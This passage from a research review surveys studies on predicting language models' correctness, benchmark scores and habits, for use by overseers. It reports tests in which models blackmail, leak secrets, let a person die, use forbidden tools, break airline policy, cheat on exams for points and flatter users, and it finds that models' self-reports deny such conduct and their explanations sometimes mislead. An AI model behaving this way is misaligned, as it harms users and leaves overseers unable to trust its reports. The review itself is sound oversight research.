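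The AUROC scores are more informative. They lie between 0.73 and 0.76, so the predictors learned something about which questions a target would miss, but not enough to predict a wrong answer on many of them. Qwen scored 0.006 higher than Llama at predicting Llama's correctness and 0.031 higher at predicting its own. With about 3,500 test questions, each score is uncertain by roughly ±0.02. The experiment therefore makes a large advantage from self-knowledge unlikely for these two models, but it could easily have missed a small one.

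It also doesn't rule out an advantage for a stronger model when the answer is hidden. When Xiao and colleagues ran the hidden-answer test on Qwen3-8B and the older Qwen2.5-7B, the newer model was better at predicting whether either model's answers were right. Its AUROC was 0.751 on the older model's answers, where the older model scored 0.719, and 0.756 on its own answers, where the older model scored 0.714. Perhaps a model that can attempt a question can better judge how hard it is for others.

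Ashuach and colleagues raise a different objection to the null result, which is that similarity between models may hide any information the target has about itself. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether a target would answer correctly from the internal state of either the target or an outside model, after that model had processed the question.

Across all questions, the outside classifiers did about as well as those using the target's own state for two of the three models on factual questions and for all three in mathematics. On questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, the classifiers using the target's own state did better in all nine factual comparisons, but not in mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that success on a factual question depends on what a particular model remembers, while any model that processes a math problem can detect how hard it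 is.

The target's advantage on factual questions is small. With a 32-billion-parameter model added to the outside predictors, predictions from the target's own state were still better on trivia questions, by 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC. The choice of questions also puts outside predictors at a disadvantage, because on these questions any sign that the outside model will succeed is a sign that the target will fail. An overseer would face the full mix of questions, where the target's advantage is close to zero.

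### Asking a strong model or training a small one

Xiao and colleagues next trained a single Qwen3-8B on the combined records of eight models, with the target model named in each example. They call this a generalized correctness model. The table compares it with other ways of judging the answers of two targets, Gemma3-27B and Llama3.1-8B. All of the predictors saw the answer they were judging.

| Predictor | Gemma: accuracy | Gemma: AUROC | Gemma: calibration error | Llama: accuracy | Llama: AUROC | Llama: calibration error |
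|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained probability of "yes" | 78.9% | 0.707 | 0.197 | 74.1% | 0.807 | 0.219 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 80.7% | 0.725 | 0.166 | 78.0% | 0.833 | 0.161 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted with five past examples | 83.3% | 0.796 | 0.119 | 81.1% | 0.862 | 0.103 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the target's record | 79.6% | 0.811 | 0.037 | 79.2% | 0.857 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on eight models' records | 83.6% | 0.865 | 0.029 | 82.0% | 0.890 | 0.023 |

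Gemma is right on 78.8% of the questions, so the first row's accuracy is no better than the baseline. That row is probably meant as self-report, but Xiao and colleagues don't name the model that gave the probabilities. The row's AUROC for Llama (0.807) is closer to Qwen3-8B's score on Llama's answers in the untrained grid (0.819) than to Llama's score on its own answers (0.717). Llama3-70B is a clearer case of self-report. Its confidence in its own answers had an AUROC of 0.584 and a calibration error of 0.200, while the 8-billion-parameter model trained on eight records had 0.849 and 0.025 on the same answers.

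The trained predictor beat the prompted Qwen3-32B, which has four times as many parameters, on every measure when Qwen3-32B saw only the question and the answer. Given the target's five most similar past answers, each marked right or wrong, Qwen3-32B nearly matched the trained predictor's accuracy, but its probabilities remained much less reliable. Qwen3-8B gained nothing from the same kind of examples, which suggests that a predictor has to be fairly capable to learn from past answers in its prompt. This comparison is some of the best evidence here that strength helps, though it covers only two models from one family.

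Most of what the trained predictor learned applied across targets. In a version where it was given only the letter of the chosen answer, removing the target's name lowered its accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3% but its AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. On Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model whose record it had not been trained on, it reached an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi's own record. The general predictor had eight times as many training examples, so the comparison isn't quite even. Still, someone judging whether a visible answer is right may do better with many graded answers from other models than with a modest record of the target.

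The skill carried over less well to new kinds of question. On the trivia set TriviaQA, the predictor trained on MMLU had the same AUROC as one trained on trivia, about 0.896, but its calibration error was higher, at 0.105 compared with 0.023. Adjusting its probabilities with 5% of the trivia data reduced this error to 0.031.

### What models know about their own chances

Instead of relying on an outside predictor, one can ask a model whether its own answer will be right, but much of its confidence may reflect how hard a question looks to any model. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models, before they tried questions from six benchmarks, whether they could answer them. For each benchmark, the researchers picked one or two typical models and asked each the same questions 20 times. They compared each model's share of "yes" replies with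 a consensus, the average of all the models' replies about their own chances.

The consensus predicted a model's success better than the model's own confidence in six of seven cases, and the seventh was a virtual tie:

| Benchmark | Target | AUROC, own confidence | AUROC, consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (SQuAD) | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 |
| General knowledge (SQuAD) | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 |
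| Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 |
| Law (LegalBench) | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 |
| Olympiad mathematics (Omni-MATH) | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 |
| Scientific code (SciCode) | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 |

The consensus averages models' reports about themselves, whereas a cross-model mean averages their actual performance. Like that mean, it probably works because the same questions are hard for different models. Averaging over many models also cancels out their individual quirks, which asking a single model 20 times doesn't do, so this comparison alone can't show that models lack self-knowledge.

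Moran and Whiting therefore looked at pairs of models that disagreed about their chances of answering correctly, and checked whether the more confident one did better. They measured this with Kendall's tau, a correlation that runs from -1 to 1. It was 0.037 on general knowledge and 0.025 on olympiad mathematics, and the correlation disappeared among models of equal overall accuracy. On MATH, however, tau was 0.072 and did not depend on differences in accuracy. The correlation there came from pairs in which only one model had been trained to reason at length. When asked whether they could solve a problem, models with this training often solved it first and then reported the outcome. Solving the problem first also helped Qwen judge Llama's visible answers, but it is little help to an overseer who wants to avoid running the model.

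On general knowledge, the models' shared confidence had a correlation of 0.59 with their shared performance. The correlation was only 0.23 on the questions that divided them, which are the ones where an overseer most needs a forecast.

Greater capability doesn't reliably improve a model's judgment of its own chances either. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their probability of success before attempting each of 1,140 Python tasks. They turned off hidden reasoning so that no model could solve the task before giving its estimate. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. Among Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident and seemed better at telling the tasks apart. Llama and GPT models showed no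 such trend, though several of them still told the tasks apart better than most Claude models, as measured by AUROC.

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models learn from their own record. They offered each model nine paid coding tasks in a row, chosen so that the model could solve about half, and let it see its earlier results. The model earned a dollar for each success and lost a dollar for each failure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet started turning down tasks, and by the fifth offer it accepted about half of them, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly all. Sonnet had learned that it often failed, and its profits rose, but its AUROC did not, so it was no better at telling which tasks it would fail.

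Working through a longer task didn't reliably help models predict whether they would succeed. In a third experiment, ten models tried to repair real software, with up to 70 tool calls each, and re-estimated their chances of success after every call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling their successes from their failures after finishing than at the first step, and the reasoning models did no better than the others.

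A record can also help by showing a model its usual grade. In *RPRA*, Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) had eleven models predict, before answering, whether a judge model would call their response "great", "ok" or "bad". Larger models, especially those trained to reason, often predicted their grades fairly well, while small ones did as badly as random guessing or worse. This is weak evidence that larger models are better at judging their own abilities, because "great" was their most common grade on most of the datasets, so always predicting "great" would often be right.

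The researchers then gave each model a "report card" with its most common grade on each dataset and in each subject. Average accuracy rose by 55 points for Llama 3.2 1B and 37 points for Llama 3.3 70B, but hardly changed for Llama 3.1 8B and fell by 10 points for the smallest model, MobileLLM. Fine-tuning four small models had similarly uneven effects, from a gain of 52 points to a loss of 2.

The report card shows a model's usual grade, which is the most-common-answer baseline. Llama 3.2 1B's usual grade was "bad" on four of the five datasets, so predictions about it could improve greatly just by copying the card. The largest gain for this model, 91 points, came on a mathematics contest with only 30 problems. Ashley and colleagues also used different questions to score the predictions made with and without report cards, which makes the exact gains unreliable. The usual grade might still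 help a system choose between a small model and a large one, but it doesn't identify which of the small model's answers will be exceptions.

### From single questions to whole benchmarks

An overseer that can forecast a model's overall score may not need to know which questions the model will miss. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2026) tested whether a predictor can forecast the score from a written description of the experiment alone. They collected 2,290 results from published papers and had a language model describe each experiment's task, the source of its data, and how the researchers prompted and scored the model. The descriptions left out dataset names and results. The predictor then forecast each score on a scale from 0 to 100.

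The main test used 1,523 results from papers published in 2025, after the predictors' training data ended. The targets were GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The error is the average absolute difference between the forecast and the actual score.

| Predictor | Average error, in points | Correlation with real scores |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the average score | 23.0 | – |
| Averaging the most similar descriptions | 21.2 | 0.22 |
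| Decision trees trained on the descriptions | 21.4 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 21.4 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19.5 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 22.5 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.6 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 15.5 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 14.6 | 0.62 |

GPT-5 was clearly the best predictor. All the predictors had the same descriptions and targets, so their results are directly comparable. The weaker language models beat the constant guess by at most 3.5 points. Reasoning before the forecast helped both models whose reasoning could be turned on or off, but GPT-5 with minimal reasoning still beat every Qwen model. An error of 14.6 points is still large for practical use, because a benchmark score forecast at 60 could easily turn out to be 45 or 75.

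GPT-5 also forecast scores more accurately than people did. Six graduate students and a professor in the field each forecast 20 scores, with an average error of 19.6 points, while GPT-5's error on the same 140 descriptions was 13.6. To rule out that GPT-5 had seen the results, Park and colleagues also had it forecast 79 scores from new papers before search engines had indexed them. Its error was 15.0 points, or 14.0 with web search, against 25.5 for always guessing the average. On the 23 forecasts in which it was more than 50% confident, the error was 9.3.

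On the main data, a tool for searching earlier papers reduced GPT-5's error from 14.7 to 14.0 points but raised Qwen3-32B's from 19.6 to 20.8. GPT-5 ran about three searches per forecast and Qwen about one. As with the marked examples in Xiao and colleagues' study, the more capable model benefited more from extra evidence.

GPT-5's forecasts probably relied more on information about the benchmarks than about the target models. There were only two targets, both from the company that built GPT-5, so a good forecast depended mainly on estimating how hard a task would be for models of that generation. A predictor could do that well without being able to predict which of two similar models would score higher. GPT-5's errors were slightly larger for GPT-4o (15.2) than for the older GPT-4 (13.9), perhaps because GPT-5's training data contained more results for GPT-4.

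Newer models still have difficulty predicting the results of experiments. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, collected 288 ideas that language models had proposed for eight machine-learning tasks and asked models how much each idea would change the result. Predictions from the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, explained about half of the variance in the outcomes. All the models underestimated the size of the changes.

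## Predicting how often models flatter, lie or break rules

A benchmark score depends largely on how hard the task is, which a strong predictor can judge. How often a model gives in to a user or breaks a rule depends more on the model's habits, and there is no right answer for a predictor to work out. Blandfort and Pawar ran one of the largest tests of whether models can forecast such habits, measuring nine behaviors in twelve model configurations from six labs. Six were small or mid-sized models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each run once with reasoning off and once with a little reasoning.

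They compared fifteen ways of forecasting the results. They tuned the methods on one part of the data, wrote down what they expected to find, and then scored the methods only once on the held-back rest. Nine of their thirteen expectations held, one held partly and three failed. The numbers below come from the held-back data unless noted otherwise.

### From one measured rate to a score

In the pushback test, for example, the target model answers 20 multiple-choice questions in each MMLU subject, and after each correct answer the user insists on a different option. If the target gets 15 law questions right and then gives up six of those answers, its measured rate for law is 0.40.

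Each method forecasts that number. In direct self-report, the target reads a short description of the situation and estimates in how many of 100 such cases it would change its answer. In self-prediction with the exact items, the target reads each question with the user's objection and predicts what it would do. The forecast is the average of its 20 predictions. A control version refers to capable AI agents in general instead of "you". The cross-model mean is the average rate among the other models, so if they gave up 30% of their correct law answers on average, it forecasts 0.30 for law.

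The researchers made these forecasts for 23 held-back subjects and correlated them with the measured rates. In the example, the cross-model forecast for law is 0.10 too low, but that doesn't affect the correlation if the error is the same in every subject.

A method's overall score is its average correlation across 93 combinations of model and evaluation. Of the 108 possible combinations, Blandfort and Pawar dropped nine in which the model never showed the behavior and six in which the measurements were too noisy.

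### Which forecasts were best

| Evidence | Who answers, and about whom | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The target, about itself | +0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The target, about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The target's measured rates in other conditions | The target, about itself | +0.19 |
| The target's measured rates in other conditions | Claude Sonnet 4, about the target | +0.28 |
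| The exact test items | The target, about itself | +0.24 |
| The exact test items | The target, about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | Other models, each about itself, averaged | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured rates | Nobody | +0.53 |

Asking models directly about their own behavior was nearly worthless for predicting it. Models did better when they saw the exact items, but they didn't seem to use them to learn anything about themselves. They did just as well when asked about AI agents in general (the difference was 0.03 in favor of the general question, with an interval that includes zero). A model's answers about itself also fit other models' behavior (+0.25) almost as well as its own (+0.27).

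After Blandfort and Pawar accounted for the cross-model mean, self-prediction with the items still had a correlation of 0.12 with behavior (interval 0.05 to 0.20), so a little self-specific information may remain. Most of that correlation came from two evaluations, pushback and discrimination. It isn't proof of self-knowledge, because it could also reflect something in the items that the other models' average misses.

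The comparison between Claude Sonnet 4 and the target is closer to an overseer's situation, because both read the same behavioral record. Sonnet 4 predicted better, +0.28 to +0.19, but the order was reversed on the development data, which covered only the six smaller models (+0.23 for Sonnet 4 and +0.27 for the targets). In another test on the development data, each of those six models read every model's record and predicted the others (+0.25) as well as itself (+0.24). An outsider with the record seems to predict about as well as the target, and there is no sign that the target has special insight into its own record.

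The cross-model mean beat every method that involved asking a model. Like the consensus forecasts of correctness, it works because models resemble one another. It also uses measurements from the exact condition being forecast, while the analyst, Sonnet 4, had to extrapolate from other conditions. However, it requires that somebody has already run the same test on other models.

### How much of a behavior is specific to one model

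Blandfort and Pawar use the cross-model mean to estimate how much of a target's behavior is its own:

$$\text{model-specific share} = 1 - \left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^2$$

Here *r* is the correlation between the cross-model mean and the target's measured rates, and *c* is the noise ceiling. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that a linear forecast accounts for. Dividing *r* by *c* first avoids counting measurement noise as a real difference between the target and other models.

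If *r* is 0.60 and *c* is 0.80, then *r/c* is 0.75, its square is about 0.56, and the model-specific share is 0.44. Without the correction for noise, the share would be 0.64. In the actual data, the median *r/c* was 0.69, so the typical share was about one half.

The share depends on which other models are in the pool. Adding a close relative of the target would improve the pool's predictions and lower the share. A large share therefore means that these models predicted the target poorly. It doesn't show that the target could do better by describing itself.

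The nine behaviors differ greatly in how well other models predict them:

| Behavior | Direct self-report | Self-prediction with items | Cross-model mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a wrong exam answer that is worth more points | +0.02 | +0.29 | +0.89 |
| Answering exam questions correctly | +0.06 | +0.43 | +0.83 |
| Asserting something it disbelieves, under pressure | +0.08 | +0.20 | +0.73 |
| Abandoning a correct answer under pushback | +0.03 | +0.37 | +0.67 |
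| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.00 | +0.06 | +0.46 |
| Handing an airline customer over to a human | +0.08 | +0.22 | +0.38 |
| Treating applicants differently by demographic group | -0.11 | +0.26 | +0.31 |
| Blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die | +0.19 | +0.18 | +0.30 |
| Breaking airline policy for an insistent customer | +0.01 | +0.11 | -0.09 |

The top four rows are short tests, three of them built on the same exam questions. Other models are an excellent guide on these tests but a much worse one on most of the agentic tasks, where the model uses tools over many steps.

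The cross-model mean failed completely on airline policy. In this test the model plays a customer service agent who operates a simulated booking system, and the customer keeps demanding a change that the rules forbid. The software doesn't block the change, so the model has to refuse. The model-specific share was about 0.97, compared with 0.62 for the forbidden tools and 0.04 for exam accuracy. The exact share is uncertain, because the test set had only seven conditions with eight episodes each, and the cross-model mean had scored +0.32 on the development data. It is clearer that nothing else worked well either, since the best of the listed methods that ask the target reached only +0.13.

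The best way to predict blackmail, leaking and lethal inaction was to observe the target model in made-up scenarios. GPT-5.5 wrote scenarios from a general description, the target acted in them, and a grader recorded what it did. The results had a correlation of +0.56 with behavior in the real test, against +0.30 for the cross-model mean. Showing GPT-5.5 the real test materials lowered the correlation to +0.27. The scenarios it then wrote copied surface details of the originals, such as an inbox full of emails, but rarely recreated the pressure. Targets behaved well in nearly all the copies of the lethal scenario, though some had let the person die in up to 85% of runs of the original.

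However, this kind of sampling averaged only +0.14 across all nine evaluations, and it requires running the target model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) applies a related idea to ChatGPT models. Its hypothesis is that forecast rates generally fall within a factor of two to five of the real rates.

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 never blackmailed, leaked or let anyone die in the test, with or without reasoning. A predictor can't rank their conditions, because every rate is zero. The researchers also can't tell whether these models are safe in such situations or merely recognized a test.

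### Whether frontier models forecast better

Blandfort and Pawar found no detectable difference in self-knowledge between frontier and smaller models on four short evaluations: exam accuracy, pushback, exam cheating and discrimination. The frontier models' self-reports scored 0.02 higher on average, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17. When given the exact items, the frontier models averaged +0.36 and the smaller ones +0.32.

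Capability could still have an effect. The interval includes an improvement of 0.17, which would be large compared with an average self-report score of 0.04. The researchers had decided in advance that an advantage below 0.05 would be negligible, and they couldn't rule out a larger one, so they report only that they detected no advantage.

An appendix plots each entry's self-prediction score against its accuracy on the exam questions, instead of grouping entries into two tiers. Accuracy had a correlation of +0.48 with direct self-report, which is not statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.12), and +0.04 with self-prediction with the items. A larger study might confirm a trend in self-report, but the current evidence is even weaker than the *p*-value suggests because three models appear twice among the twelve entries.

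With the exact items, a little reasoning raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's self-prediction by 0.19 and GPT-5.5's by 0.06, and lowered Sonnet 5's by 0.03. On the question about AI agents in general, DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 gained 0.28 and 0.26, and Sonnet 5 lost 0.05. Reasoning helped DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 at least as much with the general question as with the exact items, which fits the researchers' view that any gains at the frontier come from a better theory of AI assistants.

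Such a theory should also help an overseer predict other models, but the comparison between tiers doesn't measure this directly. Each model predicts itself, so GPT-5.5 and Llama 3.3 differ both as predictors and as targets. GPT-5.5 might be a better predictor but have a target that is harder to predict.

In a closer test, the researchers scored the frontier models' item-based answers against the smaller models' behavior. The answers fitted that behavior about as well as they fitted the frontier models' own: 0.01 better without reasoning and 0.03 worse with it. Smaller models' answers fitted other small models' behavior 0.09 worse than their own. Adjusting each tier's average score by these differences gives a rough estimate of how well it predicts small models: about 0.14 for other small models, 0.22 for frontier models without reasoning, and 0.30 for frontier models with it. These estimates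 suggest an advantage for stronger predictors, but only tentatively, because the averages may cover different sets of evaluations and the frontier models were answering questions about themselves.

The tests with the behavioral record can't settle the question either. Claude Sonnet 4 was the only outside analyst on the held-back data, so those results can't show whether predictions improve with the analyst's capability. On the development data, the six smaller models also read one another's records, but the frontier models did not. A stronger model might find patterns in the same record that Sonnet 4 missed, or the record might contain too little information for any analyst to do better.

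### Other evidence on stronger analysts

Two studies from autumn 2026 tested whether newer models could predict how fine-tuning will change a model's behavior. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave each forecasting model a sample of the training data, a description of the target model and a type of failure, such as sycophancy or deception. The forecasting model then estimated the probability that training would meaningfully increase that failure. The study compares 17 frontier models fairly directly, because all of them forecast the same 426 cases from the same kind of evidence, with no training for the task.

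The forecasts were poor, with AUROCs from 0.48 to 0.65. The best forecaster was Claude Opus 4.6, which is older than several of the others. In a version of the test where half the cases were positive, the newer Claude Fable 5 was right 51.0% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 48.8%, which is about chance. Predictions based only on how often each failure had emerged in earlier training runs did better, with an AUROC of 0.71. Among frontier models, being newer or generally stronger didn't reliably help. The study provides less evidence on how weak and strong forecasters differ, because all 17 were strong.

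Chen and colleagues had the five targets, which were weaker than these forecasters, forecast their own changes. The AUROC was 0.448. This could mean that weaker models are worse forecasters, that self-knowledge doesn't help, or both.

Giving forecasters information about other models improved predictions much more than changing the forecaster did. When three frontier forecasters received a table showing how even weaker models had changed after training on the same data, their AUROC rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76. Most of the gain came from the first model in the table.

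Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, found the same order of methods as Blandfort and Pawar. They trained three models to show one trait, such as cooperation, and measured how 23 other traits shifted. They scored forecasts of these side effects by rank correlation:

| Source of the forecast | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same training on the other two models | 0.71 |
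| Telling the same model, in its instructions, to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, best versions of the prompt | about 0.35 |
| The models' forecasts about themselves | 0.24 |

Opus 5.5 is far more capable than the 9-billion-parameter Qwen models, but it predicted only modestly better than they did. The forecasting conditions also differed. Opus 5.5 could read the full definitions of the tests and gave graded forecasts, while the Qwen models forecast only whether a trait would rise, fall or stay the same. But Opus 5.5 made a single set of forecasts for all three targets, so it could not predict how they would differ. When the researchers scored only the direction of change, Opus 5.5 was right 64% of the time and the Qwen models 60%.

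Both studies support Blandfort and Pawar's conclusion that measurements of other models are more useful for prediction than a capable model's opinion. They also suggest that a stronger analyst helps only a little when it has no measurements. Neither study tested a range of analysts, from weak to strong, on a detailed record of the target's ordinary behavior.

### Self-reports that flatter

Asking a model about "you" rather than about AI agents in general changes the overall level of its forecasts, which correlation ignores. Blandfort and Pawar compared the two kinds of forecast on the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behavior. With only a description of the situation, models put their own rate 0.15 lower than the general one. With the exact items, the gap was 0.09. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they rated themselves slightly higher than AI agents in general.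 The researchers added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is less secure than the ones they planned, but the direction was the same on every harmful behavior.

Much of the bias consists of models denying the behavior outright. On the forbidden-tools test, every model asked about itself gave a rate of zero or very nearly zero in all conditions, and these answers were 0.42 too low on average. In tests on the development data with the exact items, models answered exactly zero about themselves but more than zero about AI agents in 27% of cases, and the reverse in 3%. Models seem to answer the question about "you" with a statement of policy, such as "I would not", and the general question with an estimate.

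Models predicted even less misbehavior when researchers explained the test more fully. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted an average exam-cheating rate of 0.75 from a vague description, but zero once the researchers specified that the behavior meant picking a wrong answer for points. On the forbidden-tools test, telling models in slang that such behavior is common got them to predict it, but only one model's forecasts were useful.

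An overseer can avoid some of the bias by asking about AI agents in general. With the exact items, this brought the average error in level from −0.09 to −0.02 without making the rankings less accurate. The cross-model mean had almost no bias, at −0.01.

Work on personality questionnaires also suggests that models' self-descriptions are a weak guide to their behavior. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares models' self-descriptions with human ratings. All 25 models rejected a description of themselves as deferential. Across the nine models chosen for comparison, self-descriptions and human ratings were unrelated or inversely related on every trait except wordiness.

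Models can, however, report some large changes in themselves. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) examines models that had become broadly harmful after narrow fine-tuning. Those trained on harmful trivia answers chose harmful options much more often than those trained on bad code, and they also rated themselves as more harmful (0.62 against 0.36). This is compatible with the work of Blandfort and Pawar, who asked in which situations an ordinary model misbehaves most. A model may be able to report that it has become harmful in general without being able to predict whether it will give in more often on law or on chemistry.

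### Training a model on its own record

If models don't know their own habits, developers might train them to. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models, each on its own measured answers to yes-or-no questions about behavior. They tested each model on its tendency to agree, meaning how much more often it affirms a behavior when doing so requires answering "yes" than when it requires answering "no". This tendency differs a lot between models, so general knowledge of AI assistants helps little in predicting it.

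These are the correlations between forecast and behavior on 40 categories of question that were not in the training data:

| Model | Before training | After, with its new behavior | After, with its old behavior | Average shift in behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.46 | +0.93 | +0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.76 | +0.95 | +0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +0.76 | +0.85 | +0.95 | 0.12 |
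| DeepSeek V4 Flash | -0.17 | +0.72 | +0.71 | 0.04 |

Every model got better at predicting itself, but training also changed the behavior it was learning to predict. Qwen's forecasts matched its old behavior better than its new behavior, so a developer who scored them against the original record would overestimate how well they predict the trained model. Llama's forecasts matched its new behavior more closely, the same pattern Guo and colleagues found with prompt edits. A developer has to measure the model's behavior again after training to know which has happened.

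The gains were also limited to tests close to the training material, with no consistent improvement on pushback or exam accuracy across the four models. On the discrimination test, Gemma's self-report improved by 0.41. But the cross-model mean, which uses no input from Gemma, improved by 0.12, because training had made Gemma behave more like other models. So at most 0.29 of Gemma's gain reflects better self-knowledge.

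Blandfort and Pawar also tried Binder and colleagues' training method, in which a model learns to predict a property of its response to a single prompt. Llama's accuracy on that task rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its habits rose only from 0.18 to 0.19 on the development data. They suggest that the information about a single response is already present while the model processes the prompt, so training only has to teach the model to report it, whereas a rate across many situations is not represented at any one of those moments. They haven't looked inside a model to check this, but it would explain why a model can predict its response to one prompt well but still misestimate how often it gives in.

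## Predicting answers to altered questions from a model's explanation

Models are bad at estimating how often they misbehave, but they readily explain individual answers, and a predictor can use those explanations as evidence. If a model predicts that an employee will quit and gives her short time at the company as the main reason, a reader would expect a different answer about a similar employee who has been there for years.

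Counterfactual simulatability measures how much a model's explanation reveals about its behavior. A predictor sees the target model's answer to one question and predicts its answer to a slightly altered one, with and without the target's explanation. The score is how much the explanation improves the predictor's accuracy. The test also allows a fair comparison of weak and strong predictors, since all of them can read the same explanation.

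### Early results

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong et al., 2023) was the first study to apply this idea to free-form written explanations. If a model's explanation is that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will infer that the model would also answer that penguins can fly. The researchers asked people to make such inferences about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and measured precision, the share of inferences that matched the model's answers. Precision was about 80% on yes-or-no questions. In one failure, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco rarely eat pork, then answered that pork belly is not hard to find there. Explanations that people found more accurate and coherent were no more precise.

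The 80% figure doesn't show how much the explanations helped, because nobody made the same forecasts without them. The study also contains an early hint that stronger models may be better predictors. GPT-4's inferences agreed with people's nearly as well as people's agreed with one another (0.49 against 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), while GPT-3's agreed less (0.34). But these scores only measure whether a model interprets an explanation as a person would, which it could do without forecasting the target correctly.

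The *ALMANACS* benchmark (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions made with and without explanations. GPT-4 predicted how likely two small models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, were to answer "yes" to questions on twelve topics such as power seeking and sycophancy. For each new question, the researchers gave GPT-4 the target model's recorded answers to the ten most similar questions. They then added one of four kinds of explanation, including the target's own account of its reasoning. None of the four clearly improved the predictions on average across all topics.

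GPT-4's general ability also gave it little advantage over a simple regression trained on the targets' records. Without explanations, GPT-4's average error was 0.10 for one target and 0.08 for the other, compared with 0.11 and 0.09 for the regression. The regression learned from many more examples than the ten GPT-4 saw, so here too a larger record nearly made up for a much weaker predictor.

### Explanations from 18 models

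Mayne and colleagues got a more positive result with newer and mostly larger targets. They tested 18 models, from Qwen3 0.6B to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Six of the seven datasets were tables of records about people, from which the target had to predict, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would leave. The seventh consisted of dilemmas about self-driving cars.

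For the six tables, the altered question was another record from the same dataset that differed in one or two features. Using existing records kept the alterations realistic, whereas changing one feature at a time can produce implausible combinations, such as a company executive on an entry-level salary.

Five predictor models made every kind of forecast with and without the explanation. The researchers then calculated the normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

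$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, they close 9 points of the 30-point gap to perfect accuracy, so the gain is 30%. A rise from 90% to 93% is also a 30% gain. A negative gain means the explanations made the forecasts worse.

Every target's explanations helped on average. The gain ranged from 11.0% for Qwen3 0.6B, where accuracy rose from 65.7% to 69.5%, to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, where accuracy rose from 70.4% to 81.2%. Within the Qwen 3 family, larger models gave more useful explanations. Across all targets, however, Gemma 3 4B had the largest gain despite having only 4 billion parameters, ahead of GPT-5.2 (34.7%) and Claude Opus 4.5 (28.4%). Very weak targets seem to give poor explanations, but above a modest level of capability, more capable targets were not easier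 to predict from their explanations.

The gain also depended on the subject. It averaged 42.8% on diabetes and 6.0% on the driving dilemmas, where some targets' explanations made predictions worse (Gemma 3 12B's gain was −30.4%).

### Misleading explanations and random answers

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. About 5% to 15% of explanations met this definition, including 5.8% of Gemini 3 Flash's, 7.7% of GPT-5.2's and 15.1% of Qwen3 0.6B's. The predictors may have got some of these pairs wrong even without the explanation, since the definition doesn't rule that out. But they clearly tend to be wrong on the same pairs. If each were wrong 18% of the time independently, all five would be wrong on only about one pair in 5,000. Asking several predictors instead of one would therefore give an overseer limited protection.

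In one dilemma, a car with failed brakes can hit a barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women crossing against the light. GPT-5.2 chose the barrier and explained that staying on course is generally better than swerving. When the men and women traded places, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same switch.

Hidden bias of this kind doesn't seem to explain most of the failures. In the income data, misleading explanations were more common when the altered record changed a person's education or occupation, but not when it changed their sex, race or age. This suggests that models have trouble describing how they weigh the features that matter most to the task.

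Some prediction errors come from randomness in the targets' answers rather than from the explanations. To estimate the noise ceiling, the best score possible given this randomness, the researchers had two targets answer the altered questions many times and scored a predictor that always forecasts the most likely answer. The ceiling was an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with actual gains of 35.6% and 34.9%.

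The accuracy ceiling is roughly 94% for Qwen and 97% for Gemma, and the predictors reached about 81% for both. Randomness therefore accounts for about a third of the predictors' errors on Qwen and about a seventh on Gemma. A better predictor or a better explanation could in principle remove the rest.

### The target's explanation against another model's

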